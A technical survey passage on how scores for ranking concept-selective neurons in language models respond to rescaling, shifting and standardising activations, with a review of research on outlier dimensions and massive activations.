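Researchers use different standard deviations in this formula. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, looks for MLP neurons that respond to frightening images and divides by the pooled standard deviation within the two groups, which makes the score Cohen's d. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, compare MLP neurons on prompts from a target task and from other tasks, and divide by the standard deviation over all the prompts together. If p is the share of examples with the concept, the two are related by

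total variance = pooled variance + p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

Dividing the difference in means by the total standard deviation gives d′ / √(1 + p(1 − p)d′²), which always rises with d′. The Pearson correlation between the activation and a yes/no label is the same quantity times √(p(1 − p)). On the same data, all three scores rank neurons in the same order. Applying Probeless to z-scored activations for a two-valued attribute therefore ranks neurons by the size of their correlation with the label.

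The order of operations also matters. Siam and colleagues average the absolute activation over each prompt before they compare tasks, so flipping a neuron's sign doesn't change its score. However, a constant added to the raw activations no longer cancels in the comparison, so centring them first could change the ranking. A neuron that is always at +1 on mathematics and −1 on dialogue would score zero, because its absolute activation is the same on both.

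Pearson correlation also works when the label is a number. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) correlates 5,120 coordinates of one feed-forward block's output in Qwen 3.5 27B with two measures of item difficulty. These correlations do not depend on the coordinates' scale. The paper counts a coordinate as selective for one measure if the correlation is statistically significant and stronger than with the other measure. By that standard, 4,960 of the 5,120 coordinates are selective for one or the other, so the criterion excludes very few.

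### Scores based on order

Increasing transformations can change all the scores so far, because they stretch some parts of a neuron's range more than others. A score that uses only the order of the activations avoids this. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve:

AUROC = P(a₊ > a₋) + ½ P(a₊ = a₋)

A neuron's AUROC for a concept is the probability that its activation a₊ on a random example with the concept is higher than its activation a₋ on a random example without it. A useless neuron scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. If f is strictly increasing, f(a₊) > f(a₋) exactly when a₊ > a₋, so rescaling the activations with f doesn't change the score. This can also be a drawback. In neuroscience, *Supervised learning sets benchmark for robust spike detection from calcium imaging signals* (2015) points out that squaring predicted firing rates would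 exaggerate the high ones without changing the AUROC.

If both groups of activations are normal with the same standard deviation, AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The three neurons then score 0.64, 0.98 and 0.76, which is the same ranking as under d′.

Flipping the sign of a neuron's activations changes its AUROC to 1 − AUROC. A neuron at 0.1 separates the classes as well as one at 0.9, but with low values marking the concept. *Whispering Experts* (2024) reduces toxic output by turning down neurons that detect toxic text, but it acts only on neurons with an AUROC above 0.5. It multiplies each one's output by 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5), so a neuron with B's score would keep about 3% of its output. With its sign flipped, the same neuron would score 0.02 and keep all of it.

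Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, use average precision instead. They treat each output of a model's linear layers as a classifier for one of 1,641 concepts and sort sentences from highest to lowest activation. For each sentence that contains the concept, they compute the share of sentences up to and including it that contain the concept, then average these shares. Only the order matters, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves average precision unchanged, as it does AUROC. Unlike with AUROC, reversing the order has no simple effect on the score.

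Suau and colleagues represent a sentence by the neuron's highest activation on any of its tokens. This keeps the invariance for any increasing function f, because the maximum of f(a) is f of the maximum. Averaging over tokens would lose it for transformations whose graph is not a straight line. A sign flip is more disruptive here than usual, because the highest value after the flip comes from the token that was lowest before.

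Average precision also has a baseline that varies between concepts, because a random ordering scores roughly the share of sentences that contain the concept. Suau and colleagues collected between 100 and 1,000 sentences with each concept and between 100 and 1,000 without, so this baseline could range from 0.09 to 0.91. This complicates comparisons between concepts but doesn't affect a ranking of neurons for one concept.

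Two order-based scores can rank the same neurons differently. Suppose 100 of 1,100 sentences contain a concept, and neuron D is active on 50 of those 100 and zero on every other sentence. Its AUROC is 0.75, slightly below C's 0.76. Its average precision is about 0.55, twice C's 0.27, because every sentence that activates D contains the concept. Rescaling the activations would not change either ranking. The choice of score depends on whether a concept neuron should respond to most examples of its concept or only to genuine ones.

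Increasing transformations leave average precision unchanged, but it can still depend on whether a neuron is recorded before or after its activation function. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) computes it from values recorded before the function. With the older ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, recording afterwards would only create ties. SiLU can reverse the order of two inputs because it is not increasing everywhere. It falls to about −0.28 at an input of −1.28 and rises back towards zero for more negative inputs, so an input of −5 gives −0.03 while an input of −1 gives −0.27. In a gated neuron, multiplying by the up-projection value can then reorder all the values.

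### Mutual information and the Gaussian probe

Mutual information measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label:

I = H(label) − H(label | activation)

H is entropy, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. Any transformation that can be undone leaves the same information in the activation, so rescaling, shifts, sign flips and increasing transformations don't change the score.

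Mutual information has to be estimated from a sample, and the estimate may be less robust to rescaling than the quantity itself. If the bins have a fixed width in raw units, the estimate depends on the scale of the activations. Dividing each neuron's range into equal parts removes the effect of rescaling and shifts, but not of other increasing transformations. Using bins that each hold the same number of examples removes the effect of those as well. Zhou uses ten such bins for a score that is equivalent to mutual information with equally common classes, divided by its maximum. Mutual information does not show which class a neuron favours, so Zhou multiplies the score by a sign. As written, though, the expression inside the sign function is always zero, because averaging the bins' class probabilities, weighted by each bin's mass, gives 1/C for each of the C classes. The difference in a neuron's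 mean activation between classes is a safer guide to direction.

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, introduced the Gaussian probe that Antverg and Belinkov later compared with Probeless. It fits a normal distribution to the hidden-state dimensions for each value of an attribute and uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability of each value:

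P(v | a) = p(a | v) P(v) / Σ p(a | v′) P(v′)

Multiplying a dimension by c divides every density p(a | v) by |c|, but this factor cancels, so the predictions stay the same. Shifting a dimension doesn't change them either, because the activation and the fitted means move together. Each greedy step picks the dimension that most improves the probability of the correct labels on held-out words. Rescaling and shifting don't affect these probabilities, so the order of selection stays the same.

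Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also use a prior when fitting the distributions, which keeps the estimates stable when words are few. The argument therefore holds only if the prior rescales along with the data. It does, because they set its centre to the empirical mean and its spread to the empirical variance of each dimension. A prior with a fixed spread, say 1 for every dimension, would have made the scores depend on the units of the activations.

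The probe assumes that activations are normally distributed, so its scores can change under an increasing transformation such as cubing, which makes a normal variable non-normal. Each score is a lower bound on mutual information, and Torroba Hennigen and colleagues note that the bound is looser for dimensions that do not fit the assumption. Some of those dimensions may rank low because of the shape of their distribution.

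Of Antverg and Belinkov's three rankings, Probeless was the most consistent across languages and the Gaussian ranking the least. Dimensions with a wide range of values could produce this pattern by appearing in every Probeless list. But the Gaussian probe also avoids dimensions that repeat what it has already selected, so small differences between languages could decide which of several near-duplicates it picks. The comparison cannot separate these two explanations.

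For the three example neurons, with equal numbers of concept and other tokens and normal distributions, the scores are:

| Score | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | A, C, B |
| Mean activation | 11 | 0.6 | 4.5 | A, C, B |
| Variance | 17 | 0.13 | 1.25 | A, C, B |
| Standardised difference (d′) | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | B, C, A |
| Pearson correlation | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.45 | B, C, A |
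| AUROC | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.76 | B, C, A |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.16 | B, C, A |

### Counting how often a neuron fires

Studies of multilingual models often use a score that records only whether a neuron is active. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, call it language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. For each MLP neuron, they find the share of tokens in language k on which the output of the activation function is above zero. They divide these shares by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and compute the entropy:

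LAPE = −Σ p′ₖ log p′ₖ

A neuron that fires in only one language scores 0, and one that fires equally often in every language gets the maximum score. Tang and colleagues select the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, after excluding those that rarely fire in any language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) still uses the same count.

Rescaling activations by a positive constant c does not affect LAPE, since ca > 0 exactly when a > 0, but shifting them does, because it moves some of them across zero. Suppose a neuron's gate value is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −1 on French text and −2 on German. The neuron fires on 16% of French tokens and 2% of German ones, and its LAPE is 0.38 out of a possible 0.69. Subtracting its overall mean of −1.5 changes the shares to 69% and 31% and the LAPE to 0.62, so a clearly French neuron looks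 almost neutral. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore preserves LAPE, but full z-scoring, which also subtracts the mean, does not.

Centring can also change which neurons are eligible. Tang and colleagues require a firing probability above the 95th percentile of all the probabilities, which was 0.515 for the largest LLaMA-2 model. At that cut-off, the example neuron would fail before centring and pass after it. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) describes LAPE as heavily dependent on such thresholds, so reporting the score alone does not fully specify a ranking.

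A sign flip replaces each firing probability p with 1 − p, which can erase a neuron's selectivity. For example, it turns probabilities of 10% and 2% into 90% and 98%, raising LAPE from 0.45 to 0.69. This matters little for Tang and colleagues, who count how often the gate is positive, because the gate in a SwiGLU neuron has a definite "on" direction. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* that SiLU always has the same sign as its input. A sign flip would matter if the score instead counted how often the product of the gate and up-projection is positive, because the sign of that product is arbitrary.

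Tang and colleagues also tried a version of LAPE that replaces firing probabilities with mean activations. Rescaling doesn't change this score either, provided the means are positive, because dividing by their sum cancels the scaling factor c. Silencing the neurons it selected for one language reduced performance in other languages more than silencing those selected by LAPE. The scale of the activations cannot explain that difference. One possible reason is that a few very large activations can dominate a mean, but each counts only once in a firing probability.

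Zhao and colleagues compute a "mean activation difference" from firing probabilities, so rescaling does not affect it, although it usually does affect scores with that name. They also propose their own score, the gap between a neuron's highest firing probability for any culture and its second highest. Both scores tend to be higher for neurons that fire often. A neuron that fires on 60% of tokens for one culture and 50% for another has a larger gap than one that fires on 4% and 0.2%, but LAPE on its own ranks the second neuron well above the first.

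In vision research, a common selectivity score takes the difference between a unit's mean activation for one class and its mean activation for everything else, then divides it by the sum of the two means. Rescaling the activations doesn't change this score either, but adding a constant to them does. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) shows that the score can reach its maximum of 1.0 when only a single image activates the unit.

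### Per-token normalisation

Dividing each token's activations by the length of its activation vector can reverse a comparison between tokens. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a plural noun whose vector has length 10, and 2 on a singular noun whose vector has length 5. The raw activation is higher for the plural, but after division the values are 0.3 and 0.4, so the singular is higher. This reordering can change even AUROC and mutual information, which stay the same under any increasing transformation of a single neuron's activations.

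Dividing a token's activations by their length does not affect LAPE, because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign. LayerNorm does affect LAPE, because it also subtracts the average over the token's neurons, which can change signs.

Zhou uses another score that survives per-token normalisation. It is how often a neuron is in the top 1% of its layer on images of the target emotion, minus how often it is there on other images. Each layer has 18,944 neurons, so the top 1% is about 189, and dividing every activation in the layer by the same number leaves the same 189 on top. The score is insensitive only to a scale that the whole layer shares, though Zhou describes it as insensitive to activation scale. Multiplying one neuron's activations by ten while leaving the rest unchanged could move it into the top 1% on every image.

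The table shows whether each score stays the same under each operation. The operations are applied to a single neuron, except in the last column, where every token's vector is divided by its length.

| Score | Rescaling | Shift | Sign flip | Any increasing transformation | Per-token length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means (Probeless) | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Mean or maximum activation | no | no | no | no | no |
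| Mean absolute activation | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Variance | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| d′ or Pearson correlation | yes | yes | size only | no | no |
| AUROC | yes | yes | becomes 1 − AUROC | yes | no |
| Average precision | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Mutual information (exact) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Gaussian probe | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| LAPE | yes | no | no | only if signs stay the same | yes |
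| Top-1% frequency | no | no | no | no | yes |

A score has to say "yes" in the first two columns to survive z-scoring.

### What invariant scores leave out

An invariant score does not measure how large a neuron's activations are, and their size may affect the model's output. Suppose A, B and C are MLP neurons whose output weight vectors all have length 1. The presence of the concept then changes their average contributions to the residual stream by 2, 0.6 and 1, respectively. These are the raw differences in means, so Probeless ranks the neurons correctly by this measure and d′ does not. A neuron that is always 0.001 on concept tokens and 0 on others has a perfect AUROC but adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

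If neurons' output weight vectors differ in length, a researcher has to multiply each neuron's difference in means by the length of its vector. The product measures how much the neuron adds, but not what later layers do with it.

Harada and Hamada found that changing the neurons with the highest average precision shifted a probe's readings more reliably than it shifted the labels the model generated. This fits the distinction between encoding a concept and using it. But they did not test neurons ranked in raw units, so the result does not show that ignoring activation size caused the difference.

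Scores based on a neuron's rank discard even more. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) studies TabPFN, a model for tabular data rather than language. The paper ranks the model's 2,304 neurons by mutual information with a medical diagnosis and scores each neuron by −log of the share of neurons with mutual information at least as high. The top neuron always scores log 2,304, or 7.74, however little information it carries about the diagnosis. In one task, a neuron with this maximum score was not statistically significant in the paper's combined test, which also considers how specific a neuron is to one diagnosis.

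### Nearly constant neurons and extreme tokens

Dividing by the standard deviation can also make rounding error look like a signal. Zhou ran the model in bfloat16, a compact number format in which neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart. A neuron that stays very close to 0.502 would be recorded as either 0.5 or 0.504. If each value appeared half the time, the z-scores would be −1 and +1, as if the neuron were switching between two states. Zhou computed means and variances in a more precise format, which limits errors in the sums but cannot restore digits already lost to rounding.

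With enough tokens, a neuron that is pure noise has about the same mean in both classes, so its d′ stays near zero. But d′ can mislead when the difference between classes is tiny, either because the difference is real but irrelevant or because it arose by chance in a small sample. For example, a difference of 0.0001 in a neuron with a standard deviation of 0.0001 gives a d′ of 1, the same as C's.

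Siam and colleagues add 0.000001 to the standard deviation before dividing. This prevents division by zero but lowers the score of the neuron just described by only 1%. A larger constant would suppress more of the noise, but it would have units, so the score would depend on scale again. With a constant ε, example neurons A, B and C score 2/(4 + ε), 0.6/(0.2 + ε) and 1/(1 + ε). Their order is B, C, A when ε is below 1 and A, C, B when it is above 2. Excluding neurons below a minimum standard deviation avoids this gradual return to the raw order, though the cut-off still depends on units.

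Min-max scaling divides by the neuron's range instead, so it also removes the effects of rescaling and shifting, but the range depends only on the two most extreme tokens in the dataset. Suppose C's values span 8 units over 10,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without, and its difference in means is 0.125 after min-max scaling. If we add one token on which C's value is 100, the difference falls to about 0.01, whereas d′ falls only from 1 to about 0.7 and AUROC changes by at most 0.0002. Min-max scaling can therefore push hidden-state dimensions with massive activations on a few tokens down a ranking, even if they separate the concept well on every other token.

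## What happened when researchers standardised activations and looked again?

We can work out algebraically which scores can change when activations are standardised, but we have to measure how much a ranking changes in a real model. Sajjad and colleagues normalised the hidden-state dimensions of four models and measured how well the normalised representations worked for other tasks. They then ranked part-of-speech neurons in two of the models, with and without z-scoring.

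### Four normalisations on four models

Sajjad and colleagues studied BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, a 2019 model that learns to predict words in varying orders. Each model has an embedding layer followed by 12 transformer layers, all with 768 dimensions. For every word, they normalised the vectors of 50 to 200 occurrences in Wikipedia and averaged them into one vector per layer.

Besides z-scores, min-max scaling and unit length, the researchers tried all-but-the-top, which subtracts the mean vector and then removes the directions along which the vectors vary most, about seven in this case. A direction usually combines many dimensions, so all-but-the-top changes what each coordinate represents, whereas z-scoring changes only its units.

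Sajjad and colleagues first compared the cosine similarity of word vectors with human ratings of word similarity, and used the vectors to solve analogies. Scaling the vectors to unit length made no visible difference, since cosine similarity already divides by length. Min-max scaling made the results worse. Z-scoring raised the average score of BERT's last layer from 0.530 to 0.583, but lowered that of its embedding layer from 0.495 to 0.480. It also lowered the scores of RoBERTa's last two layers. The researchers suggest that activations in these layers vary so little that dividing by their standard deviations amplified noise.

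They then fed the word vectors into a recurrent network and trained it on six language tasks. The table gives results for the last layer on two of them. In QNLI, the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and the score is the percentage correct. In STS-B, the task is to rate how similar two sentences are, and the score is the correlation with human ratings, times 100.

| Model | QNLI, raw | QNLI, z-scored | QNLI, all-but-the-top | STS-B, raw | STS-B, z-scored | STS-B, all-but-the-top |
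|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.5 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 78.5 | 82.1 | 81.3 |
| RoBERTa | 73.2 | 81.4 | 79.4 | 64.3 | 82.7 | 74.5 |
| XLNet | 66.6 | 82.2 | 80.5 | 73.2 | 82.4 | 82.8 |
| GPT-2 | 63.8 | 79.6 | 67.7 | 27.4 | 80.2 | 47.0 |

These gains came from the network learning better from information the raw activations already contained. Z-scoring is reversible, so it adds no information, and the network could have learned the same rescaling in its first layer. GPT-2 fits this explanation. Its embedding layer scored 80.4 on QNLI before z-scoring and 80.5 after, while layer 6, in the part of the model with very high variance, rose from 65.0 to 81.6.

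### A second look at part-of-speech neurons

Sajjad and colleagues used Linguistic Correlation Analysis, the elastic-net probe that ranks neurons by weight. They trained it to predict parts of speech from all 9,984 hidden-state dimensions of BERT and of XLNet, once on raw activations and once on z-scored ones. They counted how many of the top neurons came from each layer.

After z-scoring, BERT's last layer went from having the fewest top neurons to having among the most. In XLNet, the embedding layer had no top neurons before z-scoring and more than any other layer afterwards. The share from the next layer, which had dominated the raw ranking, fell.

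The elastic net's penalty alone could produce the XLNet result, because it can remove a whole layer from a raw ranking if the layer's activations are small, however much information they encode. Z-scoring XLNet's embedding layer raised its QNLI score from 69.6 to 80.7, which supports this reading.

BERT's last layer is harder to explain. Z-scoring raised its QNLI score by only 0.3 points but moved it from the bottom of the layer counts to near the top. A ranking can therefore change greatly even when normalisation barely affects accuracy on another task.

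The experiment covers one property and two models, and Sajjad and colleagues call it preliminary. They report how many neurons in each list come from each layer, but not how many neurons the two lists share. These counts show only the minimum by which the lists differ. Suppose each list has 400 neurons, and the first has none from the embedding layer while the second has 100. At least 100 neurons in the second list must be new, so the overlap is at most 75%. It could be lower, because even two lists with identical layer counts might share no neurons.

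To show that the z-scored ranking is better, Sajjad and colleagues would have had to train new probes on the top neurons from each list and compare their accuracy. They also don't mention choosing new penalties for the z-scored activations, so some of the change may come from the penalty's strength.

Sajjad and colleagues' caveat that a neuron's variance may signal its importance is easiest to test on the neurons with the most extreme values.

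### Dimensions that dominate a similarity score

An outlier dimension is a hidden-state dimension whose mean or variance is far larger than that of the others. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, call such dimensions "rogue" and studied how they affect cosine similarity in the same four models. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is a sum with one term per dimension:

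cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

They averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens to find each dimension's share of the total. If all 768 dimensions contributed equally, each would have 0.13%. In layer 11 of XLNet, a single dimension had 99.6%. One dimension had 88% in layer 11 of BERT, and three together had 97% in the last layer of GPT-2. In Word2Vec, an older model that gives each word a single fixed vector, the largest share was 3%.

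A dimension might contribute a large share of the similarity without doing harm. If it has nearly the same high value on every token, it raises the similarity of all pairs by a similar amount and hardly affects which pairs are most alike. To test this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top dimensions and checked how well the remaining ones predicted the original similarities. Without its top dimension, XLNet's last layer explained only 2.8% of the variance in those similarities. GPT-2's last layer still explained 82% without its top dimension, but only 23% without its top three. In these layers, the top dimensions largely determined which tokens counted as similar.

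Standardising brought cosine similarity closer to human ratings in nearly every layer; the exceptions were early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough for the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outliers also had very high variance. After standardising, the last layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones, which agrees with the gains that Sajjad and colleagues found in late layers.

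Neuron rankings in raw units have the same weakness. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first token of the input. Suppose such a dimension has an activation of 100 on first tokens and 0 everywhere else. English plurals can start a sentence without an article, so perhaps 5% of the plural nouns in a dataset come first but only 3% of the singular ones. The dimension's difference in means is then 2. A neuron with an activation of 1 on every plural noun and 0 on every singular noun has a difference of 1, so Probeless would rank it below the rogue dimension. If the dataset has equal numbers of plural and singular nouns, z-scoring changes the rogue dimension's difference to about 0.1 and the neuron's to 2.

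Timkey and van Schijndel tested which dimensions the models used by setting each one to zero in one of the last four layers and measuring how much the predicted probabilities changed, averaged over 10,000 predictions. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominated similarity changed the predictions very little. The mismatch between a dimension's share of similarity and its influence on predictions was smaller in BERT. They also note that removing a rogue dimension often had more effect than removing an ordinary one. They claim that a dimension's share of similarity greatly overstates its influence, not that these dimensions have no influence.

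### Removing outliers can cripple a model

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *BERT Busters*. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its LayerNorm gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half the layers. LayerNorm is the last step of each layer in BERT. BERT-base has two such outlier dimensions, 308 and 381.

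Kovaleva and colleagues set the gain and bias of both dimensions to zero in every layer, which changed 48 of BERT's roughly 110 million parameters. This raised BERT's prediction loss on Wikipedia text from 2.30 to 4.53, while removing two random dimensions raised it only to 2.31. In RoBERTa, removing two outliers raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85. Removing the two dimensions from BERT after fine-tuning it for STS-B lowered its score on that task by 44 points.

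Parameter size alone predicted the damage poorly. When the researchers instead disabled the 24 gain-and-bias pairs with the largest biases anywhere in the model, the loss rose to only 3.42. They conclude that the damage also depends on large parameters occurring at the same position in layer after layer.

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022), Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues repeated the experiment over five fine-tuning runs. Removing the two outlier dimensions cut BERT's average accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 84.5% to 58.4%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 84.5%. The outlier dimensions' values also correlated with how common each token was in the training data. Without these dimensions, BERT's attention no longer concentrated on punctuation and special tokens, which may explain the drop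 in accuracy.

To test whether token frequency causes outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained smaller BERT models from scratch. Removing the worst outlier lowered accuracy by 12.7 points in a model trained on ordinary text, but by only 2.4 points in one trained on text where they had replaced many common tokens with rare ones. They acknowledge that the second model was also less accurate before the removal, at 76.8% compared with 79.6%.

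Their definition of an outlier makes their results harder to compare with other studies. A dimension qualifies only if its parameters are large across the layers and removing it hurts MNLI accuracy at least five times as much as usual. This excludes large dimensions whose removal does little damage, so it is partly true by definition that outliers matter. Such dimensions do exist in another BERT model, where Puccetti and colleagues found two dimensions with extreme parameters, and removing one of them alone did not cause the expected drop.

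If removing a dimension damages a finished model, that also doesn't show that the dimension holds information found nowhere else. BERT could learn to do without both of its outlier dimensions, losing at most 2.9 points on any task when Kovaleva and colleagues removed them before fine-tuning instead of after.

### Massive activations behave like constants

Chen and colleagues trace the interest in large activations to failures of low-precision inference, where a few huge values leave too little resolution for the rest. Some extreme values occur only on particular tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a single value that is above 100 and about 1,000 times the median size in its hidden state. On a short text, LLaMA2-7B has at most four among roughly 40,000 values. They occur in two dimensions of the hidden state,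 on the first token and on the first full stop or line break.

When Sun and colleagues set those four values to zero in the layer where they first appeared, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.47 to infinity, and its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69.0% to 36.8%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values caused no loss in performance. When they instead set the massive activations to their average values, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.9%. Performance therefore depended on the values being large, but not on how they varied with the text.

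The model therefore uses these values, although they encode almost nothing about the text. A ranking by zero-ablation would put them near the top, while a ranking of concept neurons should leave them out.

Z-scoring does not handle this case well, because it computes the mean and standard deviation over all tokens. In LLaMA2-13B, massive activations occur only on the first token, where one dimension averages about −1,278. In a text of 4,096 tokens, this one value gives the dimension a standard deviation of about 20 (1,278 divided by the square root of 4,096). Suppose the dimension has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the other tokens and differs by 0.5 between plural and singular nouns. After z-scoring, that difference is 0.025 if the statistics include the first token and 1 if they exclude it. Leaving out the first token could therefore move the dimension from near the bottom of the ranking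 to near the top.

The effect of ablation also depends on which average is used. Sun and colleagues used the average at the positions where massive activations occur. The dimension's average over all tokens would be only about −0.3, so substituting that value at every position would remove the massive activation and probably do as much damage as zeroing it.

Massive activations can also lie outside a model's outlier dimensions. Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, using an earlier definition that requires large values on many tokens and in many layers. None of these dimensions contained the massive activations.

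### Does high variance signal importance?

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, offer the most direct support for the idea that variance signals importance. They fine-tuned eight models on five binary classification tasks. They then tried to solve each task by applying a simple threshold to the value of the single highest-variance dimension, rather than by removing dimensions.

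This one dimension reached an average accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2, compared with 81.9% for the full model, and 69.4% for BERT, compared with 83.6%. When Rudman and colleagues tested every dimension in turn, accuracy correlated strongly with variance, but the highest-variance dimension was not always the best. On QNLI, using only BERT's highest-variance dimension lost 22% of the full model's accuracy, while using only the fifth-highest lost less than 1%.

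Fine-tuning could create some of this correlation. It trains the model to separate the two answers, and a gap between a dimension's mean activations for the two answers adds to its total variance, so high variance may result from encoding the task. This can't explain all of the correlation, because GPT-2's top three outliers existed before fine-tuning, but the correlation may be weaker for concepts the model hasn't been fine-tuned on.

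The search for thresholds also depended on the units of the activations. Rudman and colleagues tried thresholds at steps of 0.5 on either side of the mean. Each step is a tenth of a standard deviation for a dimension with a standard deviation of 5, but 1.7 standard deviations for one with a standard deviation of 0.3. The search therefore gave high-variance dimensions more useful thresholds. This would matter little if the two answers were equally common and had similar spreads, because the mean would already be a good threshold. Repeating the test with AUROC, which needs no threshold, would show how much of the correlation remains.

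### Do these findings conflict?

Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing the dimensions that dominate similarity had little effect, while Kovaleva and colleagues found that removing outliers caused severe damage. One reason for the difference is that Timkey and van Schijndel removed a dimension from one late layer at a time, whereas the severe damage came from removing outliers in every layer. When Kovaleva and colleagues removed both outliers from only BERT's last layer, it did not disrupt the model, and removing them from the last two layers raised the loss only from 2.30 to 2.67.

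GPT-2 was also the least sensitive model that Kovaleva and colleagues tested. In a large version of GPT-2, removing one dimension raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.2, but removing six together increased perplexity more than 300-fold. Testing one dimension at a time can therefore miss the importance of a group.

The two studies also measured different things, so their conclusions can both be correct for the same dimension. Suppose a dimension accounts for 76% of cosine similarity and 1% of the total influence on predictions. Its share of similarity overstates its influence by a factor of 76, but its influence is still nearly eight times the average for 768 dimensions.

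The removal experiments show that a dimension ranked low after standardisation isn't necessarily safe to remove. None of this is an argument against standardising recorded activations to study what neurons encode, since that doesn't alter the model.

Outlier dimensions also make it risky to confirm a ranking by ablation. Removing BERT's two outliers hurt every task that Kovaleva and colleagues tried, from judging grammar to comparing sentences. If one of these dimensions topped a raw ranking for plurals, zeroing it would probably disrupt plurals along with other abilities. A researcher who measured only plurals could mistake this for proof of a plural neuron, so the test should include unrelated abilities.

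### Newer models

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing outlier dimensions from the last layer of eight more recent models in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median size was in the top 1% of all values in that layer. They set all of a model's outliers to zero together and measured how often the model correctly predicted the first token of the next word. The second column of the table gives the outliers' average size, in standard deviations above the mean size of all last-layer activations.

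| Model | Outlier size | Number of outliers | Accuracy, full model (%) | Accuracy, outliers removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 9.8 | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.6 | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.9 | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 10.8 | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 8.8 | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Stable LM 12B | 9.2 | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 |
| Gemma 9B | 17.2 | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 |
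| OPT 13B | 29.1 | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 |

Removing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. Six of the eight models therefore relied heavily on their last-layer outliers, unlike BERT. In most of the models, the outliers raised the probability of common tokens such as "the", a sensible default guess. By contrast, Puccetti and colleagues had found that BERT predicted common tokens more often without its outliers. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the type of model and the definition of an outlier may explain the difference.

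The two models with the largest outliers lost the least accuracy when those dimensions were removed. They also had the fewest outliers, but their loss was the smallest even per dimension removed. In OPT, the outliers' effects on the output nearly cancelled after multiplication by the output weights. A ranking by activation size would have put OPT's four outlier dimensions first, although they barely affected its predictions.

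Macocco and colleagues updated the removal experiments but did not rank neurons again after standardising. They also studied only hidden-state dimensions. *Less is MoE* (2026) provides some evidence about MLP neurons in Qwen1.5-MoE, a model that sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks. It ranks these neurons by Fisher score, which estimates importance from squared gradients, and finds that the top 12 all have extremely large activations. But the score grows with the square of the activation, so the formula itself produces some of this agreement between high scores and large activations.

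Researchers still disagree about why extreme values arise. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small models with a separate, protected channel for their answers. The models recreated the outlier inside that channel, which the paper interprets as evidence that the outlier has a function. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found that massive activations grow during training as a model becomes more resistant to small, deliberately harmful changes in its input vectors.

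Although outliers can serve a function, particular ones are not inevitable. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a model with 1.4 billion parameters that avoided the usual outliers because its developers replaced Adam, the standard training algorithm. Kovaleva and colleagues found that even two published copies of BERT-base, which share the same design, had outliers at different positions and with opposite signs. A raw ranking can therefore put different dimensions first in each copy, even if both represent a concept equally well.

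## Can the same model be rewritten so that its neurons rank differently?

The two copies of BERT-base had different weights and computed different functions, so their outliers unsurprisingly differed. A stricter test is to change one trained model's weights without changing any of its outputs. If a score then ranks the neurons differently, the score depends on how the weights are written, not only on what the model computes.

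### Rescaling one MLP neuron

A ReLU neuron with input weights v, bias b and output weights w adds ReLU(v·x + b)·w to the output of its block. Since ReLU only sets negative numbers to zero, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. Multiplying v and b by c therefore multiplies the activation by c, and dividing w by c cancels the change:

ReLU(cv·x + cb) · (w/c) = ReLU(v·x + b) · w

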